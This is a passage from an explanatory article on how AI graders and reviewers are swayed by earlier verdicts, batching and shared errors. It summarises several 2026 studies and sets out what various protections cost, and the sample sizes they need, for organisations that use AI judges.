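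On one task that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4.1 responded almost the same way whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have been responding to being told that the text had failed before rather than to the number, which would not be anchoring in the usual sense. The models tested are also well behind current ones, which may behave differently.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score. On a summarising task, the earlier score still lowered the model's own scores by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. But when the model classified marketing messages, the instruction removed the effect of a wrong label. Without the instruction, seeing the label reduced accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent. With it, accuracy was 74 per cent whether the model saw the label or not. Since the instruction is unreliable, it is safer to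 leave the earlier judgment out.

Companies may unintentionally expose AI reviewers to other judgments. To save money, they often put many items into one prompt, so the model judges each item after reading all the others and writing verdicts on the earlier ones. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave small open models 2,000 items in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. The shuffling changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. For somewhat larger models, the figure was 6 to 15 per cent.

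Human graders marked one student's answer correct. A model also marked it correct when it saw the answer alone, but marked it only partly correct in two of three batches with other answers. Both the other answers and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other.

Repeating the batch in different orders had limited benefit. After Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders, 52 to 60 per cent of the changed decisions remained, partly because the same items were still together. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that average ratings can stay distorted even when the order is random. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving the model one ambiguous item at a time. Storing the model's processing of the shared instructions avoids most of the extra cost.

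A fresh session may also help an AI find faults in work it produced itself. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A review in a new session scored 28.6 per cent on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, which was not reliably worse. A second review in the original session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7 per cent. The study therefore suggests that an AI's earlier review can interfere with its next one, but not that a fresh session is always better.

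A fresh session makes an AI reviewer unexposed but doesn't make it independent. If the grader gave a 9 because it learned in training to favour long answers, it will probably give another 9 in a new session. Different models can share weaknesses too. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared criticisms of 82 scientific papers and found that 21 per cent overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers and 3 per cent between pairs of human reviewers.

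Shared errors limit how much extra reviewers can add. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as good as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, five AI reviewers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than two. A human reviewer who makes different mistakes may add more than several further models.

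### What the protections cost

| Protection | Extra work | What the organisation may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | Reviewers take longer to read it | The benefit of the AI's right verdicts |
| Staged release | Several recorded judgments per case | Little, if reviewers eventually see everything |
| Unexposed second reviewer | A second full review | The AI's help with that review |
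| Separate judgments combined by rule | A further review when the two disagree | The chance to discard a bad AI judgment, if no person settles disagreements |
| Fresh AI session | Another run of the model | Background that the reviewer may need |

Hiding the verdict does not necessarily save time. Every form of help that Jain and colleagues tested slowed raters down, and search results alone, without a verdict, slowed them most. Losing the AI's advice can matter more than the time, since raters without practice did better with the AI's reasoning and verdict whenever the AI was right.

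Using an AI as a separate reader can reduce staffing, but it shifts some of the work to discussions that settle disagreements. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Swedish breast-screening trial in which an AI replaced one of two radiologists. This halved the number of independent human readings without reducing the number of cancers found, but 38 per cent more cases needed such a discussion. Everyone in those discussions also sees the AI's opinion. Sossavi and colleagues cite later evidence from the same trial that people in the discussions gave less weight to the AI's warnings than to radiologists' warnings.

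Few organisations can provide an unexposed reviewer for every case. They could reserve these reviewers for decisions where a mistake would be serious and for scores close to a pass mark, where a small influence can change the outcome. However, some borderline cases may be missed because the grader has already influenced the first rater's score. For example, an answer that deserves a 4 might get a 6 and so not look borderline.

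A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose a company wants to know whether seeing the grader's scores raises its raters' marks, and the marks of exposed and unexposed raters on the same answer typically differ by about 2 points in either direction. To estimate the average difference to within 0.2 points, with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about

$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 2}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

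answers with both kinds of mark. Jain and colleagues' first unaided raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, the unexposed marks would take about 15 hours of work, though whole answers would take longer than sentences. The company would also have to assign raters to the two groups at random.
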